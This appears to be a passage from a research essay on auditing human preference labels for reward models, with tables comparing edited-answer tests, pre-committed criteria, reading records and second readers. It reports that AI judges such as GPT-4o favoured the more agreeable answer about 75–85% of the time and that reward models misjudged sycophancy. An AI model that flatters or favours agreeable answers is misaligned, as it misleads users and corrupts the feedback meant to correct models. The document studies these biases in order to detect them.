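For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The models disagreed with people on 40.6% of these pairs, not much better than the 50% expected if both chose at random. A reward model can therefore choose agreeable responses about as often as people do, but in the wrong cases. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

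Editing answers can reveal preferences that researchers would miss if they only inferred weights from recorded choices, as the jargon result shows. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. In pairs edited to differ mainly in jargon, people usually rejected the answer with more of it. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary data, which would help explain the gap, but part of the gap could also arise because different people judged the two sets. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the edited pairs and at 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

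Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. On sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although with only 100 pairs this could easily be chance.

The sycophancy edits also changed more than tone. One question asked whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". A more agreeable answer might endorse that opinion, so a person who picked it may have shared the opinion and not cared about the flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to isolate a single quality more strictly. It instructs an AI model to improve one attribute of an answer, preserve all the others and check that it has done so, and uses the results to train reward models.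 Even with such instructions, removing a confident tone may mean adding doubts, which changes what the answer tells the user.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had everyone who judged the pairs write a justification, but their published results use only the votes. Counting how many people who chose the more agreeable version mentioned its agreeableness would be an easy, direct test of disclosure. People would probably mention it more often than in ordinary rating, since the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one respect.

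Edits can also test a theory of how a particular rater judges. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers an annotator's policy from past safety labels, then has GPT-4o make a minimal change to an example that should reverse its label. The annotators' new labels matched the predictions for most of the edited examples. The annotators included AI models from the GPT and Qwen families, which, unlike people, can judge thousands of edited examples without getting tired or suspicious.

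### Committing to criteria before seeing the answers

In Uhlmann and Cohen's police chief experiment, evaluators seemed to redefine merit to suit the male applicant. In another experiment in the same 2005 paper, evaluators committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the bias disappeared. This suggests that having raters commit to their criteria before they see the answers could stop them from shifting their standards to suit the answer they favour.

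However, the police chief result did not replicate. *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues including Uhlmann, repeated the experiment with many more people. Men slightly favoured the female applicant, and women had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which credentials evaluators considered important. Evaluators who thought themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to favour the male applicant.

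Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or participants may have guessed the study's purpose, as those who had taken part in a similar study were more likely to favour women. Norton and colleagues' experiments still support the general idea that people adapt their reasons to their choice. But Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, and its result is hard to rely on much because the bias that commitment was meant to remove did not reappear in their study.

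*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides better evidence. Participants evaluated studies that compared home care with day care for children. Some had to say whether random assignment or statistical matching was the more valid method before they learned what each study had found. Their beliefs did not predict their evaluations, whereas the other participants thought less of a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs. Those who committed in advance also changed their minds more in response to the evidence.

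Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and separated what people believed from what they hoped. Some parents believed that home care was better but used day care, so they had a motive to hope that day care was just as good. Beliefs influenced the evaluations but hopes did not, so the study could not show whether committing to criteria in advance removes the influence of hope. The study therefore supports commitment for a rater whose political beliefs affect how they judge an answer about rent control, but it is less relevant to a rater who wants a client's model to win.

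A rating form could show only the request, ask the rater to weight some criteria, and then reveal the answers. The rater then can't decide after reading the answers that warmth was what mattered. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 8 and warmth a weight of 2. Answer A scores 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, a total of 26, while B scores 5 and 2, a total of 44. But a rater charmed by A might sincerely give it 5 for accuracy and give B only 4, and A would then win by 50 to 36. Fixing the weights in advance doesn't keep the same bias out of the scores, though someone else can check the accuracy scores.

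In the large collections of human reasons, raters don't set their own criteria for each request before reading the answers. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines set priorities in advance, but the company chose them and they apply to every request. CoVal's participants rated criteria after ranking the answers. STEP-GRM, a reward model that judges one criterion at a time, generates its criteria after it is given both answers. A project that asked raters to set criteria in advance would have to let them add more later, since nobody can foresee every merit or danger in an answer. The form could mark these additions as late so that a reader could examine them first.

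### Recording what raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded raters' behaviour while they judged. They took 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had three people judge each one. The text was blurred except where the rater placed the mouse cursor, so the software could record which words each rater uncovered, for how long and in what order. After choosing, raters picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

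Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially rejected ones, which suggests that many decided partway through.

| Reading behaviour | Relation to agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Going back to reread | More common among raters who agreed |
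| Going back and forth between the two answers | More common among raters who disagreed |
| Average number of moves between sections | 2.42 among those who agreed, 2.56 among those who disagreed |
| Average reading time per word | 315 milliseconds among those who agreed, 338 among those who disagreed |
| Share of words uncovered | No clear difference |

These differences are too small to identify individual bad labels. The gap in moves between sections, for example, is only about a seventh of a standard deviation. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of quality, because two raters who both enjoy flattery will agree. de Langis and colleagues suggest using reading patterns to flag raters who may be unsure or careless. That seems reasonable if a flag leads to a second look rather than automatic removal.

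A reading record is more useful for disproving a specific reason. If a rater writes that B omits the third step, but that step is in a paragraph of B the rater never uncovered, the record shows how the mistake happened. If a rater praises A's final example without uncovering it, that example can't have been the reason for the choice. But the software ignored words uncovered for less than 160 milliseconds, and readers normally skip short words, so a gap of a word or two isn't enough to disprove a reason.

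The record can't confirm a reason in the same way. A rater who lingered over the praise in A may have enjoyed it, found it irritating or read slowly. Rereading the chosen answer could have led the rater to prefer it, or it could have been a final check on the choice, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. The record also can't show loyalty to a client, which a rater has before reading anything. The researchers didn't test whether people who gave accuracy as their reason read differently from people who gave helpfulness. They compared the stated reasons only with agreement, and found no statistically significant relation.

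Reading through a small moving window is also unnatural. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight of them liked it, and seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down.

### Giving the reason to a second reader

A company can also give the two answers and the written reason to someone else, hide the rater's choice, and ask which answer the rater picked. It would first have to remove any direct statement of the winner, such as the opening sentence that HelpSteer3-Preference requires. It would also need other readers to guess without the reason, because the better answer is often obvious. If readers guess correctly 70% of the time without the reason and 85% with it, the reason has halved the error rate.

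Passing this test shows only that the reason describes something that favours the chosen answer. The rater may have chosen the answer for a different reason, or may not have chosen it at all. In the experiment that secretly reversed people's moral opinions, judges could estimate the false ratings quite well from reading the arguments.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A reason that points to the wrong answer may reveal a misclick or a software error, as some reasons in Wu's experiment would have. A reason that fits both answers equally may come from a rater with no real preference, or from a careful rater in a hurry.

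The reader can check factual claims instead of guessing the choice. Rastogi found that in about 32% of cases where a model named a specific fact as missing, the profile contained it, which a reader could see from the profile alone. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, workers who could see another person's rating and supporting passage corrected most of the mistaken ratings. Checking a medicine dose or a legal claim takes more knowledge, and a company that has to pay an expert might do better to have the expert rate the answers instead.

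A true claim in a rater's written reason shows something about the answer, such as that it gives the correct boiling point for ethanol, but not whether the rater knew this when choosing. A false claim is a good reason to send the comparison to another rater, though the label may still be right if the chosen answer is better for some other reason.

An AI model could do this reading cheaply, but the question it is given should be narrow, such as whether the figure is correct. If it were asked whether the rater chose well, its own biases would affect the answer, including the strong bias toward agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges.

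### Costs and what each test can catch

The table compares the tests on the four defects that an approval can have.

| Test | Main cost | Wrong-kind reason | Mere cause | Factual mistake | Too much weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers | Careful rewriting, control edits and extra raters | Yes, if someone thinks to edit the right feature | Yes, on the same condition | Only if an edit changes the disputed fact | Yes, over many pairs |
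| Criteria fixed first | Extra time on every request | Partly, since scores can still bend | Very little | No | Yes, if the weights are sensible |
| Reading record | Special software and slower reading | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if the rater missed a passage | Sometimes, if the rater stopped at a small fault |
| Second reader | Another person's time, and sometimes expertise | Only if the rater wrote it down | No | Yes, if the reason is specific | Rarely |

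Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people $1 per judgment for four of the five features, or about $300 per feature for 100 pairs. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so recording how people read was cheaper per judgment once the software was built. Both were research projects with online workers, and trained raters would cost more.

Of these tests, only edited pairs can reliably expose an influence that raters don't know about or won't admit. But a company could afford them only for a sample of its comparisons. They would show how often praise sways raters, but not which of the remaining labels were decided by praise. The company could use that estimate to reweight its data or rewrite its instructions. To remove individual labels, it would still need second readers, who can catch an error such as a wrong boiling point but can't detect a rater's hidden liking for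 praise. One edit, showing the same two answers to another rater in the opposite order, is cheap enough to use on every comparison.
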